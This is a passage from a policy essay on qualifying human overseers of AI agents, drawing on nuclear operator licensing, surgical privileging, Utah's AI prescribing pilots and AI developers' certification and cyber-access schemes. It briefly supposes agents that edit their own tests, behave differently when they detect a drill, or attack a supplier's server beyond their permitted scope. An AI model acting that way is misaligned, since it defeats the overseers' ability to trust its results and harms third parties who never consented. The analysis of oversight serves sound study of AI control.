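Most of the plant's systems did not exist yet either, which complicated the walk-through. In a running plant, an examiner might hand the candidate a card with an instruction to start the standby diesel generator. The candidate leads the examiner to the right panel, points to the switches and describes what each action should do. The examiner then says how the equipment would respond. Candidates aren't allowed to start the generator, because only licensed control room operators may direct the operation of plant equipment.

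In June 2016 the NRC exempted Vogtle from holding this part of the test in the plant, and accepted diagrams, maps, pictures and mock-ups instead. The concession was fairly small, because an ordinary operator's walk-through covered 11 systems, only three of them outside the control room, and candidates would have described the tasks on those three anyway. They no longer had to show that they could find the right panel in a real building or work safely in an area with radiation, but they would have time to learn both before the reactor started. Unit 3 did not enter commercial service until July 2023, so keeping their skills fresh was probably the harder problem.

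### The passes from the cancelled plant

In July 2017 construction stopped on two AP1000 reactors at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina. Southern Nuclear hired 11 people who had already passed the NRC's examination for one of them, and asked the NRC to count those passes at Vogtle. The plants were nearly identical, but a pass is evidence that someone can do a particular job, so somebody had to show that the jobs at the two plants were the same.

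The NRC's *Southern Nuclear Operating Company Inc; Vogtle Electric Generating Plant* (2019) describes how the company did it. Instructors from Vogtle and former candidates from Summer compared the two plants' task lists line by line. Every task on Vogtle's list was also on Summer's. The differences important enough to test were in emergency planning and site procedures, such as those for plant control and administrative duties.

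Southern Nuclear trained the 11 on these procedures. It gave them a 25-question written test and five practical tasks, later added five more tasks, and required 80 percent to pass. All 11 passed. In June 2019 the NRC accepted the old passes together with the new results, after checking that the extra tests met its standards. That check was important because the company wanted these people at work and had written and marked the tests itself.

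Careful job analysis had produced two detailed task lists, which gave the NRC an alternative to trusting the resemblance or examining everyone again. Deployers would like the same option each time a developer replaces an AI model, because overseers would then need testing only on what had changed.

Comparing two systems this way would be harder for AI, though. Westinghouse had written down how an AP1000 should work, and both plants had to follow that design. Developers train a frontier model and then test it to find out how it behaves, so a list of differences between two models would depend on what the testers thought to try. Analysts could more reliably compare the parts of the system that people design, such as the agents' permissions, the logs and the stop button.

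### A general licence where safety does not depend on people

Part 53, a rule that took effect on 29 April 2026, extends the idea of starting from the design. According to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*, the rule is an optional route to a licence for a wider range of reactor technologies. Under the rule, operators still need individual licences if their plant relies on them to control an accident; otherwise, they can work under a general licence.

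The eCFR's *§ 53.800 Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* gives five criteria for the second kind. In essence, the plant's analysis must show that it meets the safety limits in every event considered without human action, and that it does not need important human actions as a further layer of protection. Credible human errors must also be unable to disable the safety features. That last condition addresses what happened at Three Mile Island, where the emergency cooling started on its own and the crew cut it back.

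The general licence goes automatically to anyone whose job may involve working the controls of such a plant, as long as they follow the licence's conditions (eCFR's *§ 53.810 Generally licensed reactor operators*). The NRC doesn't examine these operators individually. It can suspend a particular person's licence, and a licence lapses when its holder leaves the job. The plant reports the operators' names once a year.

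Under the eCFR's *§ 53.815 Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs*, the plant must still train and examine these operators, using the systems approach and NRC-approved programmes. It must remove anyone who fails a requalification examination until they have retrained and passed, and the NRC may send someone to watch. The operators must be able to evaluate emergency conditions and shut the reactor down. In its replies to public comments, NRC (2026) treats them as equivalent to senior operators, because they can direct other operators' work.

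The rule therefore moves the NRC's main check from the operator to the design and the training programme. The law firm Perkins Coie expects lower staffing requirements at these plants to reduce operating costs meaningfully for some small reactors (*NRC Finalizes a New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors*). If the design is safe whatever the operators do, examining each of them would add little. But a safety case can show this only for the events it considers. In the 1970s the NRC concentrated on large pipe breaks, and a safety case that did the same could have looked excellent despite leaving out other accidents. A deployer could make a similar argument for AI agents that can edit only a copy of the payments software, but it would have to show that the agents could not reach the original.

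### The model behind the simulator

This approach relies on simulators throughout training and examination. A simulator calculates what the plant would do from a mathematical model, which reflects what its developers understood about the plant. More hours on their simulator would only have made the Three Mile Island crew more confident in the wrong response.

During the Part 53 rulemaking, a commenter asked the NRC to drop the word "promptly" from its requirement to correct simulator faults. The NRC refused, because operators who learn that the plant behaves one way may respond wrongly when it behaves another way in a real event. The industry calls this negative training. The rule also requires plants to test their simulators throughout their working lives.

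Such tests can find a fault only if engineers have something to compare the simulator with. At an old plant, they can use records of real shutdowns and failures, but at Vogtle in 2016 they had the design documents, and the simulator and the examination were both based on that same design. If the designers had misunderstood how the reactor would behave in some rare accident, candidates could have practised the mistake and received full marks for it. Pre-operational tests can expose some of these errors, but finding the rest would require deliberately damaging the reactor.

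AI deployers have one clear advantage here because they don't need to simulate the model. An overseer can practise with the same agents the bank uses, in a copy of its systems where mistakes do no harm. The copy may differ from the real systems, though, and an agent that detects that it is in a drill may behave differently. The agents are also unlikely to produce a rare and serious failure during a two-day course, so an instructor will usually have to script one based on known failures.

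## Hospitals and clinical AI: supervised practice with privileges widened in stages

An instructor can script only the failures that somebody has thought of. Hospitals rely less on foresight when they judge people. When a surgeon wants to start performing an unfamiliar operation, the hospital lets them operate while an experienced colleague watches, instead of using an examination to predict how well they will do. It gives them more freedom as good results come in.

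The main advantage of this method is that the evidence comes from real work, so hospitals don't have to infer performance from a test. They also don't need a complete theory of competence beforehand, because a supervisor only has to recognise when a case is going wrong, and can often step in before the patient is harmed. The hospital can permit simple cases first, add harder ones later, and withdraw permission for both after a run of bad results. That flexibility is attractive for a technology that changes every few months.

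The method works only if someone can supervise, and if bad work becomes visible soon and often enough for the supervisor to notice.

### How a hospital grants a privilege

A surgeon who has removed gallbladders through a large incision for years needs a new privilege to do it through several small ones with a camera, which is called keyhole, or laparoscopic, surgery. Committees of the hospital's own medical staff consider the request.

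If the hospital grants the privilege, a period of focused review begins. The *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation (FPPE)* of the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, requires this review for every new privilege. Even surgeons who are board-certified or have worked at the hospital for 20 years must go through it.

Hospitals decide what the review involves and can set its length by time or by number of cases, according to the Joint Commission's *Standards BoosterPak for Focused Professional Practice Evaluation/Ongoing Professional Practice Evaluation (FPPE/OPPE)* (2013). Counting cases is better for rare operations, since a surgeon might not perform any in three months. Reviewers can watch the surgeon, read patients' charts, use a simulation, or ask colleagues who cared for the same patients. The Credentialing Resource Center's *Sample bylaws language for FPPE*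 also lets a proctor, the colleague who does the checking, review cases before, during or after treatment. The timing affects how well patients are protected, because a proctor in the operating room can stop a mistake as it happens, while one who reads the chart a week later can only help prevent future mistakes.

The number of cases reviewed can be small. Stony Brook Medicine's *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation/Proctoring Evaluation*, a form from a hospital in New York, specifies five reviews for a new practitioner's core practice and three for a "category 1" privilege.

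After that, the hospital continues to monitor everyone who holds privileges under the Joint Commission's Ongoing Professional Practice Evaluation (OPPE), and a worrying trend can lead to a new focused review. Hospitals must collect their own data for this and can't substitute figures from elsewhere. A bank that hires an experienced overseer of AI agents could sensibly adopt the same rule, because its agents may have different permissions and fail in different ways from those at the overseer's last employer.

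### Keyhole gallbladder surgery

Around 1990, American surgeons took up keyhole gallbladder surgery quickly, with little evidence that it was safe. Gibbs and Auerbach explain in *Learning Curves for New Procedures* why it was hard to learn. The surgeon works from a flat, magnified picture, moves long instruments from outside the body, and never touches the tissue by hand. Most surgeons attended at least one course, often two or three days long, with practice on animals. Ideally, they then assisted a colleague and operated under supervision before operating alone.

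The injury that worried people most was to the main bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut. The surgeon mistakes it for the short duct that leads to the gallbladder and cuts the wrong one. The patient may need major surgery to repair the damage. In a survey of 1,750 heads of surgery departments, the rate of bile duct injury was 0.6 percent, and it was lower at institutions that had done more than 100 of the operations. Gibbs and Auerbach think the survey understated the problem, but even its rates were higher than those for the traditional operation.

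Surgeons' organisations responded fairly early. The history by the American College of Surgeons (2021) cites a 1990 statement by the College and another society's 1991 guidelines on privileges. After several deaths and complications, New York's health department issued its own guidelines on which surgeons hospitals should allow to perform the operation, and these included supervised cases. But by then many surgeons had already taught themselves the operation on their patients.

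The best-known measurements of how surgeons learned come from *The learning curve for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Moore and Bennett, 1995), which analysed 8,839 operations by 55 members of the Southern Surgeons Club. About 90 percent of the 15 bile duct injuries occurred within a surgeon's first 30 cases, although those early cases numbered at most 1,650, less than a fifth of the total. The researchers' model put the risk of injury at 1.7 percent in a surgeon's first case and 0.17 percent in the fiftieth. Experience with the operation was the only significant predictor of injury.

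Fifteen injuries are too few to estimate the shape of the curve precisely. The profession was also learning in those years, so a surgeon's later cases may have gone better partly because other people had published warnings. But a Belgian survey that Gibbs and Auerbach cite found a similar pattern, with injuries in 1.3 percent of operations by surgeons who had done fewer than 50 and in 0.35 percent after that.

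Practice did not remove the danger entirely. Belgian surgeons who had done more than 100 operations still injured bile ducts, and analyses of such errors attribute them to problems with sight and perception when working through a camera. These problems resemble the illusions pilots have in cloud, which experience did not prevent either.

Older skills helped surgeons less than one might expect. In one study, senior residents learning the keyhole operation had about as many complications as fully trained surgeons, even though the surgeons had far more operating experience and the residents had more complex patients. Learning one keyhole operation didn't fully prepare surgeons for another. They needed about 15 to 20 cases to become proficient at removing gallbladders. Those who later took up a keyhole operation for acid reflux needed 25 to 30, though most already had basic keyhole skills. These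 results support narrow privileges and weaken the case for assuming that an engineer who directs coding agents well can oversee agents that handle customers' loans.

### What the supervised cases were for

A Japanese study compared two ways of training surgeons for gallbladder surgery. Eight surgeons did ten supervised operations each, while another eight had only two observed sessions. Over the 21 months after training, the first group had major complications in 0.5 percent of their operations and the second group in 2 percent. The groups were small and the surgeons reported their own complications, but this is still some of the most direct evidence that supervised practice makes practitioners safer.

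The Japanese surgeons' results are much weaker evidence that supervised practice identifies who is safe. A beginner with a 1.7 percent risk of injuring the bile duct in each case has about an 84 percent chance (0.983¹⁰) of getting through ten cases without an injury. An expert with a 0.17 percent risk has about a 98 percent chance. A proctor who only counted injuries would therefore pass most dangerous beginners. The Japanese surgeons presumably did better because of what they learned in the ten cases.

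A proctor sees near misses as well as injuries, and near misses are more common. If a surgeon nearly cuts the wrong duct in the third case, that is a useful warning, but a proctor has to know the operation well to recognise it. Gibbs and Auerbach report that surgeons with specialised training in keyhole methods were scarce, and that practices found experienced supervisors in various ways.

The circular argument applies to supervision too, though less strongly. A surgeon who has done 50 cases can help one who has done none, without being an authority on the operation. And if a keyhole operation went badly, the surgeon could switch to the traditional one, which everybody in the room understood. A company that supervises new AI overseers has a similar fallback as long as its staff can still do the agents' work themselves, but they may lose that skill through disuse.

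### The manufacturer's part in robotic surgery

Intuitive Surgical, which makes the widely used da Vinci surgical robot, offers surgeons online lessons, simulator practice and hands-on training, and has helped arrange proctors for their first cases. The hospital still decides whether to grant a surgeon the privilege of using the robot.

In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), Washington State's supreme court considered a robotic prostate operation with serious complications. It was the surgeon's first without a proctor. The court ruled that the manufacturer had a duty to warn the hospital, as well as the surgeon, about the robot's dangers, and ordered a new trial. This makes sense because a hospital needs to know the risks to set an appropriate number of supervised cases. It has to get that information from a company that earns more when surgeons start using the robot sooner.

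### Clinical AI: training for people, monitoring for tools

Hospitals now use AI to read scans, write up appointments and suggest diagnoses. In September 2025 the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group that includes clinicians and industry, published guidance for them called *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It recommends that hospitals at a minimum define and document how they will give users of an AI system the information and training relevant to their role. They should also consider teaching all staff the basics of AI, and decide which tools people must learn about before using them.

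The guidance does not specify a test, a number of supervised cases or a level of competence. It is stricter about the tools, which hospitals should test regularly and monitor for changes after an update, with the most frequent checks on those that influence clinical decisions. Hospitals should also report safety problems confidentially to an independent organisation. A hospital that followed all of this could learn a good deal about how often its scan-reading software misses a tumour without learning much about how often its radiologists notice.

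The Joint Commission launched a voluntary AI certification in June 2026, according to Digital Health Insights (2026). It is for hospitals and health systems, not AI products, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. One of its five areas covers education and training together with transparency. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, find it unclear who in the United States should set the rules for medical AI, validate the models and pay when things go wrong.

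Radiologists have worked with AI more than most doctors, and their organisations offer more training and recognition for it. The Radiological Society of North America introduced a certificate course in imaging AI in 2022. The American College of Radiology's ARCH-AI programme, which began in 2024, recognises imaging facilities that use AI well, rather than individual radiologists. Doctors can also become board-certified in clinical informatics, which covers health information systems generally, but they don't need that certificate to use AI. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards adopted principles that leave responsibility for the use of AI with the physician, which makes it clear who is to blame for a mistake but doesn't make mistakes less likely.

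Hospitals don't generally seem to make the use of AI a separate privilege, and the 2025 guidance doesn't suggest it, probably because hospitals treat AI as a tool. A radiologist with the privilege to read chest scans may read them with whatever software the hospital buys. This is reasonable for software that measures a nodule the radiologist can also see. It is less reasonable when the software changes which skill the job needs, as the camera did in gallbladder surgery. If an AI writes the whole report and the radiologist signs it, the radiologist's job is mostly to notice rare mistakes in otherwise good reports, and a record of reading scans unaided doesn't show that someone can do this.

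A hospital could test this cheaply with its existing system of focused review. It could give a radiologist new to the software 50 finished reports to check, some with errors added, and then decide whether to let the radiologist sign reports alone. The medical staff are the natural choice to run the test because they already run such reviews. *Medical Staff Oversight of Hospital Augmented Intelligence* (Gold, 2026) brought the broader question of their role to the American Medical Association's section for hospital medical staffs.

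*Training and Workforce Development*, a guide for academic hospitals, recommends four tiers of competence matched to how people use AI. It also warns that clinicians who overrate their understanding of AI will not notice when they need help.

### Utah's AI prescribers

Utah has applied supervised practice to the AI itself. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that regulates an industry can together temporarily waive particular rules so a company can try out an AI product under supervision. The first medical pilot, which began in January 2026, uses an AI system from the company Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions for 192 drugs. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, doctors review the first 250 patients' cases at the time and the next 1,000 afterwards.

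A second company, Nolla Health, started a one-year pilot on 5 October 2026. Its AI writes new prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Patients upload photographs of their face, and the AI recommends a cream or another topical treatment. The oversight has three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before it goes to a pharmacy.
2. Doctors then review the AI's decisions after it has issued the prescriptions. This lasts until the 500th patient, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, describes it as roughly the next 500 patients.
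3. After that, a doctor checks a weekly sample.

Utah says that its permission is not an endorsement. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla is fully responsible for monitoring its system, and its terms of service may not exclude liability for harm caused by the AI's outputs.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for an immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot because they were concerned that the AI would authorise refills without the necessary clinical oversight. The state refused, replying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a licensed physician was still approving every renewal and that Doctronic would have to demonstrate consistent safety before moving to the next phase. This was a good answer for the first phase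 but a less complete one for the later phases, which were presumably what the board feared. One advantage of working in stages is that the state and the board did not have to settle their disagreement about the later phases in April.

By May, the AI had recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctors had agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review. A disagreement isn't necessarily an AI error, since doctors also disagree with each other. The pilot has a procedure for analysing each disagreement and scoring its risk, which is more informative than the agreement rate alone.

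### What a clean record can show

Suppose Nolla's doctors find nothing wrong with the first 100 prescriptions. To see what this shows, let *p* be the AI's true error rate and assume that the cases are independent. The probability of *n* cases without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

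(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. The upper limit on the error rate is therefore about 3 percent after 100 cases without an error, and about 0.6 percent after 500. This approximation is inaccurate when *n* is very small, so the table uses the exact formula.

| Clean cases | Upper bound on the error rate | Where the number comes from |
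|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | Stony Brook, category 1 privilege |
| 5 | 45% | Stony Brook, core practice |
| 100 | 3% | Nolla, approval beforehand |
| 250 | 1.2% | Doctronic, approval beforehand |
| 500 | 0.6% | Nolla, end of the review of every case |

By this measure, a hospital's five reviews show almost nothing. Hospitals can defend relying on so few because a new surgeon arrives with years of training, a licence and references, and because a reviewer can judge how well the surgeon worked as well as whether the patient came to harm. An AI system or a new AI overseer has much less of a track record, so the judgment has to rest more on the number of cases.

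The relevant sample for an overseer is also smaller than it first appears, because it includes only the runs that fail. If an overseer watches 500 runs by AI agents and five go wrong, the overseer has had only five chances to miss something. Catching all five is still compatible with missing 45 percent of failures. A bank that wanted to show that an overseer's miss rate was no higher than 5 percent would need about 60 failures, all caught. At the same failure rate, it would take 6,000 runs for that many to occur naturally, so the bank would do better to plant them.

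### What qualifies the doctor who checks

The stages in Utah qualify the AI but do not test the doctors, whose formal qualification for the job is a medical licence. The licence is good evidence that a doctor knows how to treat acne, but weaker evidence that the doctor will notice one unsuitable prescription among 100 similar-looking ones.

Reviewers can only count the errors they notice. If a doctor notices a fraction *c* of the AI's errors, a clean record of *n* cases bounds *c* × *p* instead of the true error rate *p*, so the upper bound on *p* becomes roughly 3/(*cn*). If the doctor notices half the errors, the bound is 6 percent instead of 3 after 100 clean cases, and 1.2 percent instead of 0.6 after 500.

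The fraction may also fall over time. A doctor who has approved 80 good recommendations in a row has reason to read the next one faster, and the AI's record will then overstate its performance. Doctronic's 91 percent is slightly reassuring because its doctors evidently did not approve everything.

The state could plant 30 unsuitable recommendations, such as a retinoid cream for a pregnant patient, and make sure that none reached a pharmacy. A doctor who caught all 30 would probably miss fewer than one in ten errors of that kind. The state could also have the doctor choose a treatment before seeing the AI's recommendation. This takes longer, but it prevents the AI from influencing the doctor's choice, and the state would learn more about the AI from 100 comparisons of the two answers than from 100 approvals. It would also help if some reviewers did not work for the company.

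### Rare disasters and the first patients

Staged supervision is poor at finding rare disasters. If an AI makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 prescriptions, it has a 95 percent chance of getting through 500 without one. To show that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000, reviewers would need about 30,000 cases without such a mistake. At 500 cases a month that would take five years, and the company would almost certainly replace the model before then. Strictly, the count should then start again, or the company should at least have to show which of the old cases still apply.

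Checking a weekly sample of prescriptions finds rare mistakes slowly. If the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a week and makes one serious mistake in every 1,000, a doctor who checks 50 of them each week will find a mistake about once in 20 weeks. By then, about 20 patients will have received a bad prescription.

The calculation also assumes that future cases resemble past ones. Fadul hopes to extend the acne service to patients as young as 13, and the company is exploring birth control. Five hundred clean acne cases don't show how often the AI would overlook a patient's risk of blood clots when prescribing a contraceptive pill. Surgeons face the same problem when they begin with carefully selected patients, as Gibbs and Auerbach say experts recommend. This is safer for patients, but it makes the early record look better than the later one will be.

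Mistakes by software are also less independent than mistakes by different doctors. If the AI misreads photographs of a particular skin condition, it will probably do so for every patient who has it. A surgeon tends to improve with practice, but the AI will repeat its mistake until somebody notices and changes the software.

Even when staged practice works well, the first patients bear most of the risk. In the Southern Surgeons Club, there was about one bile duct injury for every four surgeons over each surgeon's first 30 cases. Patients could not easily tell how many of these operations their surgeon had done. Delaying the keyhole operation would also have harmed patients, since clinical trials later found it less harmful overall than the traditional one. The Japanese results suggest that more supervision would have reduced the harm done while surgeons learned, without giving up the new operation.

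Much of the early risk with AI is avoidable, because the system can make recommendations on past cases or alongside a doctor who decides independently. Fadul says Nolla tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. If the system had been correct on all of them, the upper bound on its error rate would be about 0.03 percent for similar cases, far lower than the first 500 patients could establish. The live stages would then mainly reveal problems that stored cases don't contain, such as blurred photographs or patients who leave out part of their medical history.

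A bank could similarly start a new overseer on changes that it can undo, with a senior colleague checking each approval, and only much later add payments that it cannot recall. The overseer's record on reversible changes would still be weak evidence of how they would handle irreversible ones, so the bank would have to keep the colleague checking for longer or plant faults in the irreversible changes as well.

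## Letting AI developers qualify their own users

A bank that supervises its own AI overseers learns only from failures at the bank. If a model's agents make a particular dangerous mistake once in 100,000 runs, a bank whose agents do 500 runs a month will see it about once in 17 years. If the developer's customers together do 10 million runs a month, they will see it about 100 times a month, and the developer could write a lesson about it before most customers have encountered it.

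On this view, the developer should qualify the people who use its system. Its engineers have probably spent more time with the model than anyone else, so if anyone is an expert on it, they are. When a new model comes out, the developer has also already tested it and can update its course for users the same day, while a state examiner has to start finding out how the model behaves.

Manufacturers also train the first powered-lift pilots and many surgeons who use robots, but the FAA then tests the pilots, and hospitals decide which surgeons may operate. AI developers already issue certificates in large numbers, usually without a separate organization then deciding whether the holders are qualified.

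### What the certificates test

Anthropic began certifying people in March 2026. *Four role-based certifications for the people who put Claude to work* (2026) describes one certificate for everyday use of Anthropic's Claude models, one for engineers who build applications with them, and two for architects, who design larger systems. Anthropic's Applied AI team and other subject experts designed the exams. Pearson, a testing company, administers the supervised exams and checks candidates' identities.

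Candidates have 120 minutes to answer multiple-choice and scenario questions, and need 720 points on a scale from 100 to 1,000. Anthropic doesn't allow notes or AI assistants. This prevents weak candidates from relying on a strong model, but it also means candidates never direct or stop an agent during the exam. A good score may show that someone knows what to do when an agent has edited its own tests, but not that they would notice the edit.

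According to an unofficial study site, *Claude Certified Architect — Foundations Certification Exam Guide*, designing and coordinating agents makes up 27 percent of the basic architect exam, the largest share, while reliability and managing the information a model works with make up 15 percent. itone writes in *Lessons from the Anthropic Architect exam* that most of the curriculum is about surrounding the model with fixed checks in ordinary code and passing difficult cases to a human. That is useful safety knowledge for the engineer who builds the system, but the overseer is the human who receives the difficult cases.

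A newer certificate comes closer to the overseer's job. Credly's *Claude Certified Developer* badge description includes diagnosing failures, leading incident response and operating fleets of coding agents.

Educative's *What this exam tests* says the advanced architect exam is calibrated to a "minimally qualified candidate", who typically has at least three years in systems architecture or platform engineering and six months of practical experience with Claude or something comparable. This resembles the Angoff method's barely competent candidate. Anthropic's engineers may well have met such architects at work, which would give them an advantage over a panel that has to imagine an overseer.

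The certificates last 12 months, twice as long as they did before June 2026. Under Anthropic's *Certification policies*, holders can renew by passing an open-book online assessment, with as many attempts as they need. They may have to pass the current exam if Anthropic substantially updates it. Anthropic could therefore retest people soon after a major change, but yearly renewal is slow for models that change within months.

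OpenAI's Academy badges are less demanding. Anyone with a ChatGPT account can earn one by finishing a free course and scoring 80 percent on 10 to 20 questions from a bank of 50. Those who fail can try again with a new selection. Someone with a 60 percent chance of answering each question correctly has about a 17 percent chance of getting at least eight out of ten. Over ten attempts, their chance of passing at least once is about 84 percent, even if they learn nothing. OpenAI says these badges are not certifications, so this does little harm unless an employer treats them as proof of competence. Anthropic's renewal assessment has a similar weakness.

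OpenAI (2025) announced separate certification courses and aims to certify 10 million Americans by 2030. Full certification also requires a practical project. The testing organisation ETS, the course provider Coursera and the badge platform Credly are helping with the quality of the courses and certifications. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT acts as tutor and practice space, and some role-play assessments return a score and AI-generated feedback. Role-play is closer to real work than multiple choice, but if ChatGPT's output overstates its reliability, every student could learn the same mistake.

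The number of certifications is growing quickly. Anthropic reported 10,000 certified consultants in June 2026 and had issued more than 175,000 certifications by October (Millward, 2026, *Anthropic’s Steve Corfield On Claude Frontier Academy, Adding 10,000 AI Engineers*). OpenAI expected to pass 300,000 badges for its partner firms in November, but these include sales badges as well as technical ones (Haranas, 2026, *OpenAI Partner Network Hits 2,500 Partners And 300K Badges*).

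None of these descriptions includes evidence that certified people use AI more safely. Anthropic tells holders in its policies that a certificate "isn't a guarantee of your skills", which is ordinary legal caution but also accurate. Researchers could compare certified and uncertified people, as they have in medicine, but the developer may not have the data. OpenAI says it doesn't use customers' content to evaluate its certification programme. That protects customers' privacy, but a developer then learns less from its millions of users than supporters of this view assume.

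### Access to restricted abilities

OpenAI and Anthropic also decide who may use cyber abilities that they withhold from most customers. OpenAI's scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak. The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels* explains that its Blue level relaxes some safeguards for defensive work, while its Red level adds a specialised model for offensive work, such as attacking a company's systems with the company's permission. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model* reports that the specialised model completed 95 percent of advanced cyber requests in an internal OpenAI test, while the standard model completed 1.5 percent.

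An individual who applies to Daybreak must be at least 18 and needs a paid plan, a physical security key and identity verification. The verification includes a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI may also ask organisations about their cybersecurity capabilities and the defensive work they want to do.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. The published requirements of both schemes cover who applicants are in much more detail than how well they work.

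| Access | Identity and security | Purpose | Evidence of skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak, individuals | Identity, age, security key | Professional use | None specified |
| Daybreak, organisations | Details of the organisation | Intended defensive work | Possibly a description of the organisation's capabilities |
| Anthropic, Defense | Identity or business registration, secure sign-in | Description of the security work | None specified |
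| Anthropic, Red Team | The above, plus background checks and controlled devices | Authorised offensive testing | Varies: professional certificates, published work or test reports, for example |
| Anthropic, Specialized | The above, plus managed devices with malware protection | Authority to test critical systems, and a need that Red Team access can't meet | Left to a review with the US government |

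Even the evidence for the Red Team tier concerns a related skill. A penetration testing certificate suggests that its holder can break into a network, but not that they can supervise an AI agent that does it faster. Not every user needs a certificate either, since a small testing firm can apply with two certified testers, business records and evidence of recent work, and the tier allows up to 75 approved users.

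Suppose a tester has permission to attack a bank's payments system and sends an agent to look for a way in. The agent finds a connection to a supplier's server and starts attacking that too. The tester's identity, employer and purpose are all legitimate, but the supplier never agreed to be attacked. Preventing the harm depends on whether the tester set the agent's limits properly and notices in time, and neither scheme specifies a test of that.

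This is a reasonable design for keeping criminals out. A competence exam would do little to stop them, since a skilled criminal might pass it easily. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* concedes that its checks won't prevent all misuse. But a regulator should not treat admission to such a scheme as a finding of competence. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promises training, technical support and subsidised access for people who protect essential services. A practical test at the end of that training would provide some evidence of competence.

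### The seller as examiner

Developers that certify their own users have a reason to pass weak candidates, because they earn more when more people use their products. At Anthropic, certification is linked fairly directly to sales. A consulting or engineering firm needs 1,000 certified staff, 100 customers and 15 public endorsements to reach the top tier of the company's partner network. An early Anthropic FAQ, *Claude Certified Architect*, had said that the first certificate would not affect a firm's standing.

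Firms have responded by promising to certify large numbers of people. Accenture has committed to 50,000 certified professionals, and Ascendion plans to certify its entire engineering team of 8,000 before 2027. To promise that everyone will pass, a firm must expect training and retakes to get them all through. Certifying everyone could still raise the general standard, as a driving test does, but it would not help a client decide which of the 8,000 engineers should oversee its AI agents.

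Steve Corfield, Anthropic's head of business development, said in August that somebody had to build the workforce and set the standard, and that Anthropic intended to do both (Millward (2026), in *Anthropic Hits 85,000 Claude Certifications, Eyes Partner Training Expansion*). In October he said the company was making its exams hard. The exams may well be hard without testing the right things. The nuclear industry made that complaint about the NRC's requalification exams of 1987, which were also difficult.

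Outside supervision, such as Pearson's, makes it harder for candidates to cheat, but it doesn't stop a developer from choosing easy questions or a low pass mark. To prevent that, an outside organisation would have to control both, and its fee should not depend on how many people pass. Developers also have some interest in strictness, because accidents by certified users would embarrass them. But that interest is probably weaker than their interest in immediate sales, since the accidents may happen much later or never.

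Another objection is that a developer has less reason to write an exam question whose right answer is that a bank should not use its model for a particular job at all. Current courses do teach some of the products' limits. OpenAI's catalogue includes lessons on diagnosing failures and on human oversight of agents, and Anthropic's exams cover checks and escalation. But these lessons mostly help customers use the product successfully.

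Outside test designers could write such questions. A regulator could also require every developer's exam to include a common section on topics such as automation bias and when to stop an agent. Overseers who watch agents from two developers would then need to learn only the differences between the products.

The last objection is harder to answer, because the developer may not understand its own model. Even the supplier of the Three Mile Island reactor trained operators on a misleading simulator. AI developers are arguably in a worse position, since they discover much of a model's behaviour only by testing it. Probably nobody else understands the model better in general, but the bank may know more about how it fails in the bank's own software.

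The state could reduce the danger by examining the developer's first cadre of instructors itself. Its examiners would have them review agent runs with planted faults, which independent evaluators would choose from failures at several companies. Only instructors who caught enough of the faults could certify others. This would identify instructors who had learned only the developer's list of known problems. It would not reveal faults that nobody had discovered, but neither would a state examination written without the developer.

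### What a regulator should ask for

Before relying on a developer's certificate, a regulator would need the developer to provide or accept:

- the exam questions, the job analysis behind them and the pass rates for first and later attempts, in confidence if necessary;
- a current list of serious failures and near misses reported by customers and evaluators, with the lessons and questions that now cover them;
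- a statement of what each new model changes for overseers, and a supervised retest on the important changes;
- a pass mark set by people with no sales targets, and partner tiers that don't depend on the number of certificates;
- exams open to any deployer's staff;
- a practical test of certificate holders, run by someone the developer did not choose.

The fifth condition would already change a lot. Only people at Anthropic's partner firms can take its exams, so a bank that is only a customer can't send its AI overseers, who must be competent under Article 26 of the AI Act. This may change, because Anthropic's new academy is meant for customers as well as partners.

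The practical test matters most, and it can be small. If a regulator tested 60 certificate holders picked at random and all of them passed, it could be fairly confident that no more than about 5 percent of all holders would fail, whether there were 10,000 or 175,000. The regulator should also test 60 uncertified colleagues who do similar work at the same firms. If they did just as well, the test might be too easy or the certificate might add nothing, and the regulator would not yet have a good reason to require the certificate.

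## The case for licensing the organisation, or for not licensing yet

If certified and uncertified overseers at the same firms did equally well on a practical test, the firms might matter more than the certificates. The state could then license the firm and let it choose its staff. Other critics of individual licences think it is too early to license anyone. Still others think people can't do some of these jobs at all, so a certificate would only falsely reassure the public. A regulator could accept any one of these arguments and reject the rest.

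### The organisation as the unit

The argument for licensing the organisation has three premises:

1. Whether oversight prevents harm depends mainly on staffing, time, authority and incentives.
2. The employer controls these things, and the individual overseer mostly doesn't.
3. A regulator should regulate whoever controls the outcome.

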